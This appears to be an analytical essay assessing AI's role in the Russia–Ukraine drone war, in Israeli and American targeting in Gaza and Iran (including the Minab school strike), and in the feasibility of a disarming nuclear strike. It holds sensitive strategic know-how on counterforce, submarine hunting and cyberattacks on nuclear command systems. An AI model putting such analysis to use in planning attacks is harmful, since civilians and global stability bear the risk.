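Russia responded with faster drones powered by jet engines. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of them by late September 2026. Zelenskyy said that Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. If Ukraine's rate held, 45 of every 100 drones would still get through, and if Russia launched twice as many, twice as many would get through. The 55 percent figure also doesn't measure how well AI performs, because pilots steer many of the interceptors all the way to their targets.

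### How quickly Russia matched Ukraine

Neither army has kept a technical lead for long. Molloy writes that each side adapts to the other within weeks. According to CSIS, an enemy can copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks, but encrypted software takes longer to copy. Bondar judged in early 2025 that Ukraine was ahead in software but in a constant race with Russia, according to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

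By April 2026 Russian drones could also chase a target once an operator had picked it. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told Euromaidan Press that Russia still had an important disadvantage in lacking an equivalent of Delta, which gives Ukrainian developers a large store of battlefield data for training AI. Russia's strength is mass production. Once it finds something that works, such as fibre-optic drones, its centralised industry can quickly produce it in large numbers.

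Russia can use foreign AI too. Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, cites an Anthropic report that Russian operators were giving whole espionage and weapons-development tasks to AI agents. This fits Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI might spread quickly between armies. But the Russian and Ukrainian armies are under extreme pressure to copy each other and can pick up each other's weapons from the battlefield, so a country with a lead in peacetime might keep it longer.

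### What changed at the front

The biggest change is that soldiers can hardly move in the open near the front. Drones watch and attack across a wide "kill zone", so both armies send men forward in small groups instead of massing for an assault. Shekhovtsov argues that this makes a strategic breakthrough almost impossible for either side. Tanks and trucks are also in danger well behind the front, which makes it hard to bring up supplies or evacuate the wounded.

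Drones have also helped Ukraine cope with its shortage of soldiers. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of the troops they are supposed to have, and some have as few as 30 percent. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how machines increasingly hold the front line. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked and destroyed Russian positions using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled all the machines remotely, so the attack saved soldiers' lives but not much labour.

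AI plays a larger part in some of Ukraine's strikes behind the front. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) describes AI-enabled drones that attack Russian supplies at medium range. Drones that fly hundreds of kilometres into Russia must first cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide, where satellite navigation does not work. Some find their position by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. They follow routes of more than 1,000 points, planned to avoid air defences. One model, the Lyutyi, has reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, though a person still steers it for most of the final approach.

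The attacks on refineries have had effects well beyond the battlefield. Russia is one of the world's largest oil producers, yet its petrol imports reached a record high in November 2026, according to Poda. The attacks are probably the clearest case of drones with some AI affecting a whole campaign. But they also depend on good intelligence and careful planning. A Lyutyi operator described receiving a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission.

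None of this had produced a political settlement by late 2026. Russia has occupied roughly a fifth of Ukraine since late 2022. It took less than 1 percent of the country in 2024 and again in 2025, with terrible loss of life. Ukraine has not recovered much of what it lost, and neither government has given up its main demands. Drones may well have saved Ukraine from a much worse outcome when it ran short of shells and soldiers. If so, they greatly affected the course of the war, but most of the credit would go to cheap drones and their pilots, and a smaller part to AI.

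### Whether drones have revolutionised war

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has called the war one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history. He also owns a company that makes AI-guided drones for Ukraine. Horowitz, who has no such commercial interest, made a more careful version of the argument in 2024, when he wrote that war had entered an age of "precise mass". Armies used to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones, but commercial electronics and AI have made accurate weapons cheap enough to buy in large numbers.

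Horowitz was more sceptical in 2016, when he, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" because air defences could shoot them down. Most drones then were large aircraft that cost millions of dollars. FPV drones are cheap enough for an army to lose hundreds of thousands of them, so being easy to destroy matters much less.

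*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), the best-known case against a drone revolution, appeared just after Russia's full-scale invasion. It examined wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, the region that Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over in 2020, and rejected three common claims: that drones favour the attacker, help weaker states catch up with stronger ones, and replace close combat. Azerbaijan's drones did great damage, but Armenia's air defences were mostly decades old, and Azerbaijan flew old crop dusters as bait to expose their positions. Azerbaijan was also the richer side. In the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, fog kept its drones away, and about 400 of its special forces climbed cliffs and fought through the streets.

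Calcara and colleagues built on Biddle's argument that how an army uses its weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. Biddle applied it to Ukraine in 2023. He pointed out that attacks had succeeded against thin defences, as in Ukraine's advance near Kharkiv in 2022, and failed against deep, well-prepared ones, much as they had in the world wars.

Events since then support the sceptics on the first claim. Small drones have made attacking harder, but the front was already moving slowly before they became the main cause of casualties, so they did not create the stalemate alone. *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026) raises the possibility that some of the drones' success reflects how badly the armies facing them manoeuvre. That would fit Biddle's account of Iraq's mistakes in the 1991 Gulf War. But drones still cause most of the casualties in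 two armies that have spent years learning to hide, spread out and jam them, so poor skill cannot be the whole explanation.

On the second claim, Ukraine is a difficult case for the sceptics. It is poorer and much smaller than Russia and has fewer soldiers, but it has used drones it largely builds itself to hold Russia off. Western weapons, money and intelligence helped a great deal, and Russia now has as much reason to build cheap drones as Ukraine does. Still, Calcara and colleagues based their finding that drones need expensive support on drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, and it does not apply well to a $400 machine that a soldier can learn to fly.

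The evidence on close combat is mixed. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the military analyst Amos Fox, who considers drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they cannot take or hold ground. Infantry still do most of that work in Ukraine. But a weapon that stops the enemy from taking ground can be just as important to a defending country. Drone damage to Russia's refineries also makes it hard to call drones strategically irrelevant.

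Horowitz is right that cheap, accurate weapons have transformed how the two armies fight, and Biddle's explanation of why attacks fail still holds up. Neither argument depends much on AI so far, because most of the accuracy has come from human pilots. That could change if one person could direct many drones at once. Ukraine needs this more because it is short of soldiers, but if drones needed no pilots, Russia would also no longer be limited by its supply of pilots and could use as many drones as its factories can build.

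## What AI has changed in the wars in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, armed forces have used AI mainly to find and rank targets for aircraft and missiles, whereas in Ukraine it mostly helps a drone reach a target that its pilot has already chosen. Israel used AI to find and rank targets on a large scale in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States did so in Iran from February 2026. The attackers in both wars hit targets very quickly but achieved much less politically than they wanted.

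### From sensor data to an approved strike

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) divides military AI into automated weapons, which can select or attack targets by themselves, and decision support systems, which give information to the people who decide. AI targeting systems are decision support systems, although a hurried officer may do little more than accept their recommendations.

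The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from Palantir. It works roughly like this:

1. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications supply new data. Intelligence databases supply what analysts have recorded about each site in the past.
2. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, such as missile launchers or parked aircraft.
3. Maven combines the reports about each place and shows them on a shared map.
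4. Planners sort the possible targets and decide which to attack first. In Iran they had help from Anthropic's Claude, which worked inside Maven.
5. Staff confirm the coordinates, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and take legal advice.
6. An officer with the authority to do so approves or rejects the strike.
7. After the strike, analysts check what it hit and update the records.

AI saves the most time between receiving data and ranking targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that AI had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The paper reports that AI also helped with defense by cutting the time it took to warn pilots of Iranian threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

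A faster recommendation can still be wrong. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since then. But these figures measure only how well it recognises objects in images, and software can correctly mark a building without any information about who uses it.

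Israel's two best-known military AI systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and equipment to attack, and Lavender, which lists people. Lavender looks for men whose data resemble those of known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

### Gaza

In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force ran out of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the AI system Gospel produced 100 in a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, Israel reported hitting 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war, it hit 5,000 to 6,000 in 51 days, or about 110 a day.

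AI made this fourfold increase easier, but it was not the only cause. Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and the Israeli government was willing to bomb far more heavily than before.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender. The officers said that Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 men, that about 10 percent of its identifications were mistaken, and that they often spent only about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could review the list in about five 40-hour weeks and approve some 3,700 men by mistake. The Israeli military denied this account, saying that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources and that analysts examined each target independently.

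The officers also said that commanders allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill 15 or 20 civilians. If so, much of the harm came from a rule that people made. AI made the rule deadlier by identifying thousands of junior militants as targets. The military had previously reserved this kind of attack for senior militant commanders.

A ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of war. By then, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 dead. Israel had killed most of Hamas's leaders, but the group still controlled part of Gaza and had not disarmed. Israeli soldiers killed its leader, Yahya Sinwar, in October 2024 after coming across him by chance. Israeli forces rescued eight hostages alive, and nearly all the other surviving hostages came home through negotiated deals.

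### The campaigns against Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped sift intelligence for targets. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire began two days later. Iran then kept international inspectors away from the bombed sites and reportedly still had highly enriched uranium in an undamaged underground facility.

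The ceasefire lasted eight months. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were negotiating over the nuclear programme.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel bomb Iran and kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fires missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and starts to block the Strait of Hormuz |
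| 8 March | Khamenei's son Mojtaba becomes supreme leader |
| 8 April | A two-week ceasefire begins, with Pakistan as mediator |
| Mid-April | Talks in Islamabad fail, and the United States blockades Iranian ports |
| 21 April | President Trump extends the ceasefire indefinitely but keeps the blockade |
| 7 May | American aircraft bomb military sites after Iran targets American warships |
| 17 June | The two presidents sign a memorandum that lifts both blockades and allows 60 days for a final deal |
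| Late June | The two sides exchange fire over an attack on a cargo ship, then agree to resume the ceasefire |
| 8 July | The ceasefire collapses after Iran attacks ships in the strait |
| August | There is another truce, but Trump rules out extending the ceasefire deal |
| September | Trump rejects an Iranian ceasefire proposal. Iran's Houthi allies begin an offensive in Yemen |
| 3 November | Trump's Republican Party loses control of Congress |

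In August, Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported that two major diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting without bringing a lasting agreement. The two governments were nevertheless talking through back channels, according to the Irish Times' *Iran threatens new offensive while Trump rules out extending ceasefire deal* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that by late November talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than at the start.

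CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that, as of 4 December, Iran's top security official had said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. More tankers had come under attack, and American forces had destroyed two mine-laying drones within a week. The United States had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels to enforce its blockade. Trump argued that the blockade was hurting Iran enough that he needed neither a deal nor new American strikes, though he also thought it would "make sense" for Israel to attack again.

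### How much time each target got

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after a month, while the Washington Institute gives more than 13,000 in 38 days. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst John Arquilla (2026) calculates that an average of about 500 targets a day allowed just under three minutes of attention for each. He also describes a US Air Force goal of 1,000 targets an hour, which would allow less than four seconds for each.

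His calculation divides the minutes in a day by the number of targets, which assumes that people review one target at a time, around the clock, and start only when the war begins. But a large headquarters can review many targets at once. The table shows the result for one team and for 20 teams, a number chosen only as an illustration.

| Pace | Targets a day | Time per target, one team | Time per target, 20 teams |
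|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Arquilla's average | 500 | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 13,000 in 30 days | 433 | 3.3 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 13,000 in 38 days | 342 | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Air Force goal | 24,000 | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

Reviewers would also have half as long for each proposed target if they rejected one for every one they approved. If two people had to examine every target, the staff could handle only half as many. But planners had chosen many of the first day's targets before the war, some perhaps years earlier, so they could have spent days on each.

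Nobody has published the number of reviewers or the hours they worked, so the pace of the strikes alone does not prove that the review was careless. The Air Force goal is more worrying, because even 20 teams would have little more than a minute for each target. At the pace the Air Force wants, it would need 500 teams working around the clock to give each target half an hour.

### The school in Minab

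On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building was once inside the base, but satellite images show that it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016.

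Published death tolls vary. Livingstone gave at least 168 in March, citing UN and Iranian officials, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof gave at least 175 in April. Later figures are lower. Arquilla's essay in August gave 150, and O'Connor's article in November gave 156, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, identified victims by name from dozens of sources and counted at least 157 people killed at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy. That is probably the best figure, since the higher ones date from when Iranian officials were still identifying remains.

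The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missile is strong. An American official told the Associated Press that the military knew almost immediately that something had hit the school site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack and that the attack was a war crime. In July, members of Congress demanded the results of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them in late November.

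Accounts of AI's part in the Minab school strike differ, partly because they concern different stages of the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. According to The Decoder, the military missed a note that identified the building as a school. CNN reported that the intelligence systems had warned users that the information was out of date, and that users ignored the warning.

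It is possible that people failed to correct an old record, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and an officer approved the recommendation without looking at recent images. Bloomberg's sources also blamed cuts to the staff who protect civilians, too much reliance on AI, and a late request from Trump for an overwhelming attack, which left less time to prepare targets. The published evidence does not show how much each factor mattered, or whether the missile would have hit the school if the military had not used AI.

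American forces have made similar mistakes without this kind of software. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. These cases do not rule out that AI contributed to this disaster. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures in military intelligence, even when it did not create the bad information.

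AI could cause more such failures by increasing the number of strikes. Suppose one record in 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military. A campaign against 2,000 targets would hit about two such buildings, and one against 13,000 would hit about 13, even if the software made no mistakes of its own. Arquilla writes that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals in the following weeks, and he blames the pace of the campaign. But attacks on nearby targets may have damaged some of those buildings, and he does not show which were on an AI system's list.

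The same technology might have saved the school, which had its own website and pink and blue outer walls. Some targeting experts want software to compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and alert a person if they conflict. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. In his experience, civilians often die because nobody challenges a false assumption, and AI that just copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. Since the strike, CENTCOM has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

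### What the strikes achieved

The bombing killed Iran's leader and many of its senior officials and commanders. Estimates of the death toll in Iran range from about 3,400 to 7,650. Admiral Cooper said the United States had met its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region.

But the Islamic Republic survived. Mojtaba Khamenei replaced his father within nine days, and no pro-American government emerged. Iran kept attacking American forces and tankers into December, so if Cooper's objective was to end the threat to the region, the campaign did not achieve it.

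By July the United States had few targets left to bomb. Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the list "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources quoted by the news site Axios and cited by O'Connor. Targeting software can speed up the search for targets, but it cannot create valuable ones or find weapons that no sensor has detected. In Gaza, Israel avoided this limit by adding thousands of junior militants and their homes to its lists, but that did not make Hamas disarm either.

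The Strait of Hormuz shows why destroying most of an enemy's weapons may not be enough. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through it before the war. Iran can disrupt that trade without defeating the American navy, just by frightening shipowners and insurers. Suppose Iran started with 5,000 drones and missiles that could reach the shipping lanes, and the United States destroyed 95 percent of them. The remaining 250 would allow one attack a day for more than eight months, even if Iran built no more.

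Sources disagree on how far Iran has closed the strait. CENTCOM says that in recent months it has guided out more than 4,000 commercial vessels carrying 2 billion barrels of oil, about as much oil as passed through in 100 days before the war. O'Connor, by contrast, writes of "the few oil tankers" braving an effectively blockaded waterway. Even if CENTCOM's figures are right, the United States now has to provide expensive escorts on a route that was open before it attacked.

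The war also hurt Trump at home. The disruption to oil supplies raised fuel prices around the world, and by November the Pentagon estimated that the war had cost it $48.3 billion. American support for the war has kept falling, according to O'Connor, and both Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that it probably contributed to the Republicans' defeat in the November elections. Many factors affected the result, but the party that started the war gained no lasting benefit from its first-day successes.

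### Why the pace did not bring a settlement

The Washington Institute's view is that AI made the campaign faster and larger. This is well supported for finding targets but harder to show for the campaign as a whole. In about a month in 2003, the American-led coalition that invaded Iraq hit nearly 20,000 aim points without software like Maven. The comparison is rough, since one target can contain several aim points and many of the strikes in Iraq supported troops on the ground. But it shows that an air force with enough aircraft and bombs could already attack at this pace.

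AI may have mattered more by saving labour. A 2024 study from CSET described US Army exercises in which about 20 people using Maven did work comparable to that of more than 2,000 targeting staff in the 2003 Iraq war. If that holds in a real war, AI could let smaller armed forces run campaigns that only the United States could manage before, provided they also have the weapons.

Arquilla concludes more generally that strategic air power failed again in the war and that AI made no difference. He uses the term for bombing that is supposed to defeat a country directly, without an army conquering it. The results in Iran fit his view, but such bombing does not always fail. Serbia withdrew its forces from Kosovo in 1999 after 78 days of NATO air attacks, although it had also lost Russian support and feared a ground invasion.

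Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, blames leaders' thinking about the campaign. He told O'Connor that they had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Trump declared the war won in March, while Iran was still firing missiles, and officials often cited the number of targets hit. Both facts fit Feldstein's explanation, but leaders also exaggerate their successes for political reasons. To confirm the explanation, historians would need records showing that the pace of the strikes changed what leaders privately expected or decided.

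It is also possible that no bombing campaign could have achieved what the United States wanted. Its aims at various times included a new government and an end to uranium enrichment, and on 6 March Trump demanded "unconditional surrender". Iran's leaders had little reason to believe that giving in would end the attacks, since the United States and Israel had attacked Iran twice in nine months, both times during negotiations. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter a third attack, so disarming would have left it even more exposed.

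AI can speed up strikes that achieve little, so the failure to get a settlement is not evidence against the Washington Institute's view. Running out of targets, however, counts against the idea that even faster targeting would have won the war. The other explanations are harder to tell apart, because Arquilla, Feldstein and anyone who thought the aims were impossible would all expect the same disappointing result.

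Later events suggest that extravagant aims were not the only problem. After the first months, the main American demand was that Iran reopen the strait, which is much less than surrender. Iran agreed to do so in April and June, in return for ceasefires and the prospect of relief from sanctions, but then went back to attacking ships. This is limited evidence, because by then the United States was bombing much less and Iran still had reason to fear another attack.

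In June 2025, Israel and the United States had much the same technological advantages over the same enemy, and they got a ceasefire in twelve days. The fighting focused on Iran's nuclear programme, missiles and commanders, and Iran's government could stop fighting without giving up power or handing over its uranium. This suggests that the size of the demands was an important difference between the two wars. But the ceasefire left the nuclear dispute unsettled, and the bombing resumed within a year.

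The war in Gaza suggests that the difficulty is not limited to air power. Israel also sent in a large army and fought for two years in a territory about 40 kilometres long, but it had not made Hamas disarm when the ceasefire began. AI had given Israel more targets than its air force could once have used, but Hamas's remaining leaders still preferred to keep their weapons.

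## Whether AI could make a disarming nuclear strike possible

American and Israeli forces used AI to help hit thousands of targets in Iran in 2026, yet Iran was still firing missiles and drones months later. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to do far better, within minutes and on the first attempt.

Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree about whether AI could make a disarming nuclear strike possible. An attacker could combine the three methods Lalwani describes: destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons, disabling their command and control, and stopping any weapons that survive. Missile defences might intercept a few surviving missiles, and a cyberattack might delay retaliation until the strike had landed.

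### How close to perfect a strike would have to be

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, each carrying one nuclear missile. An attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher, and each attempt is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

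If each warhead independently had a 95 percent chance of destroying its target, two warheads fired at the same launcher would both fail only once in 400 times. Firing two at each of the 100 launchers would then raise the chance of destroying them all from 0.6 to 78 percent.

In practice, many errors would not be independent. If the attacker's software mistook a decoy for a launcher, the second warhead would hit the same decoy. AI could make such shared errors more common, because one model might examine the images of every launcher, so a deception that worked at one site could work at all of them.

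Errors that affect many launchers at once make the result more extreme. If a method had a 95 percent chance of finding every launcher and a 5 percent chance of finding none, the attacker would either succeed completely or face all 100 missiles. In a less extreme case, a strike has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher, but there is a one-in-ten risk that the enemy has found a way to hide half of them. That risk lowers the chance of complete success only from 90 to 81 percent, but one time in ten the attacker would face about 50 missiles.

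The attacker would also have to know how likely it was to succeed. To be 95 percent sure that a method fails less than once in 1,000 times, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. It could practise following launchers in peacetime, but its count of failures would leave out any launchers it never detected.

How many surviving weapons an attacker could accept is a political question. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academic specialists see little value in destroying 90 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal, because the rest could still devastate the United States. The American government has long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. By that standard, AI could make a strike more attractive even if some enemy weapons would survive, although a president would still have to accept losing two cities.

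### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy, and a single survivor can carry as many as 200 warheads. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern ones are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI might help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, instruments that measure a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites used to search for wakes on the surface.

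In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) calculated how long ten American attack submarines might take to find five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. His assumptions favour the hunters, which detect everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms, know which fifth of the area each target is in, and meet no resistance. Even so, they would need about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding any one moving submarine. Their chance of finding all five would be about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180.

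American submarines patrol an area roughly ten times larger. By the same formula, ten hunters searching that area for five submarines would have about one chance in 1,000 of finding all five in 180 days.

AI could change these results by letting the hunters detect submarines from farther away. If they could hear ten times as far, they would reach the 77 percent chance in 18 days. But they would still have to follow the first submarines they found, without being noticed, until they had found the last.

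Underwater drones could in theory follow submarines from the start. Stefanick calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, spaced 10 kilometres apart so that each could hand over tracking to the next. The number depends on how far the drones can communicate, not how far they can travel. If they could signal twice as far, 25,000 would be enough, but the louder signals would be easier for the submarine to hear.

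Stefanick expects new technology, including AI, to help the country that owns missile submarines more than the country hunting them. Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, where they can protect them with aircraft, mines and seabed sensors. They can also record the local background noise all year to train their software, which is useful because noise in the deep part of the South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. He concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

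Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the technologies that people most often say will expose submarines. Only AI that analyses sonar recordings looked likely to improve detection, and only gradually. Pimpale is more optimistic about satellites that use radar to detect wakes or laser pulses to detect submarines. Sanchez's *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* judged that both would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. Pimpale also says that satellites could find submarines only temporarily and that drones would have to follow the submarines.

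Stefanick and Sanchez are convincing about known technologies, but AI might speed up the invention of new ones. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, navies would have technology that would otherwise have taken a century to develop, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. One possible route is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make sensitive magnetic detectors more practical. As of February 2026, AI was showing promise in the search for such materials but had produced no confirmed breakthrough.

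### Mobile launchers

AI has a better chance of finding mobile missile launchers than of finding submarines. Launchers are on land, where satellites can photograph them, and spy agencies already have more images than their analysts can examine. China also displays its launchers in parades, so a rival has plenty of pictures for training recognition software.

Most published studies assume that the attacker would bombard the area where a launcher might be. The more recently the launcher was located, the smaller that area is. Thirty minutes after a satellite last located it, a launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in about 2,800 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only about 79 square kilometres. AI could shorten the delay by analysing images faster, though satellites would also have to take them more often.

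The defender has cheap ways to respond. If mobile launchers drove twice as fast, the area they could be in would be four times larger. Lalwani describes other measures from a paper by Thomas MacDonald, including nets over roads and decoy vehicles. Nets and decoys would not require AI as good as the attacker's. In a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites used to track the launchers, which would be provocative but would leave gaps in coverage when launchers could move unseen.

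Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim about sensor fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors into one picture. According to Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that even an extremely advanced computer could not reliably solve the sensor-fusion problems involved in a disarming strike. One difficulty is matching vehicles in one image with those in the next. Ten vehicles can be matched across two images in about 3.6 million ways, and each further image multiplies that number by another 3.6 million. Decoys increase it again.

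Good software could rule out most of these combinations, since a truck cannot travel 200 kilometres in ten minutes. But a disarming strike requires nearly exact answers, and a defender can deliberately create confusing cases. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. Missing information is a firmer limit, since no computer could determine which of two identical trucks left a tunnel first if no sensor recorded it.

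These defences matter most once the launchers have left their bases. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrisons at known locations. A surprise attack in peacetime could hit most of them without any AI. In a crisis, the launchers would disperse and more submarines would go to sea. A strike is therefore easiest in peacetime, when a government has the least reason to attempt one. A worried country could keep more launchers on the road all the time, but this would cause more accidents and wear out crews.

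### Silos and accuracy

Missile silos do not move, and satellites have photographed them all. Their thick concrete and steel can survive all but a very close nuclear explosion. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making both hardening and hiding less effective as ways for states to protect their arsenals. Missiles have become much more accurate, and remote sensing has greatly improved.

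Accuracy matters especially against silos because the pressure from an explosion falls quickly with distance. As a rough rule, halving the distance by which a warhead misses is as effective as making the warhead eight times as powerful. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike with such weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one. The estimate excludes deaths from retaliation.

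Most of this loss of protection came from earlier advances in computing, and AI had little to do with it. AI might improve missile guidance somewhat. Countries other than the leader in AI would also benefit, because accurate missiles rely on widely available technology. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, another article by Lieber and Press, says Russia, China and Pakistan could all build them.

In 2006 the same two scholars modelled an American surprise attack on Russia. According to Pimpale, they counted 799 targets and estimated that the attack would need 2,890 warheads. The United States had only about 1,770 deployed in early 2025, although better accuracy would reduce the number needed. The model also assumed that Russian forces were on low alert.

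A country can launch its silo-based missiles before an attacker's warheads arrive. A missile takes up to half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but one launched from a submarine near the coast might take ten minutes or less. That could leave leaders too little time to confirm the attack and decide whether to launch. A country can also build more silos. The Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2025, and hundreds of new silos are part of that expansion.

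Lieber and Press's argument is stronger for silos than for hidden weapons. According to a letter on the American Physical Society's website, they did not properly compare the prospects for hiding weapons with the prospects for finding them. Sensors may improve, but so may ways of jamming them and destroying satellites. Such countermeasures cannot help silos, whose locations are already known.

### Command systems and the AI advances of 2026

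An attacker that could not destroy every missile might try to stop the order to launch them. The American nuclear command system combines more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, radio stations, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which would probably survive a direct hit. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts, but Winter-Levy thinks it could most plausibly help through a cyberattack.

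In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI could find software vulnerabilities. Nuclear command systems contain a lot of old software, which almost certainly has flaws. Pimpale cites Mythos as evidence that an attacker could use AI to confuse or delay a country's warning system, although he thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack such a system outright.

Finding a flaw in software is much easier with a copy of it, but nuclear command software is secret, and countries keep many of the systems disconnected from the internet. Mythos is therefore good evidence that AI could find flaws in this software if it had a copy, but not that any country could get one. Stuxnet showed in Iran that an attack can reach isolated systems. For a disarming strike, though, an attacker would have to get into several different systems, stay unnoticed, and disrupt them all at the right moment.

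The attacker could not test its malware on the real network, because Russia or China might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. It would have to test on a copy of the network built from incomplete information. If either country changed or repaired part of its real network, the malware might stop working there without the attacker knowing.

The owner can also use AI and, because it has the software, can look for flaws openly and run realistic tests. Its disadvantage, as in other cyber defence, is that replacing old equipment may take years.

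Even a successful cyberattack would probably only delay the order to retaliate. A ten-minute delay could be disastrous for missiles in silos, because incoming warheads might destroy them before the order arrived. It would do little harm to a submarine that could wait hours or days. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

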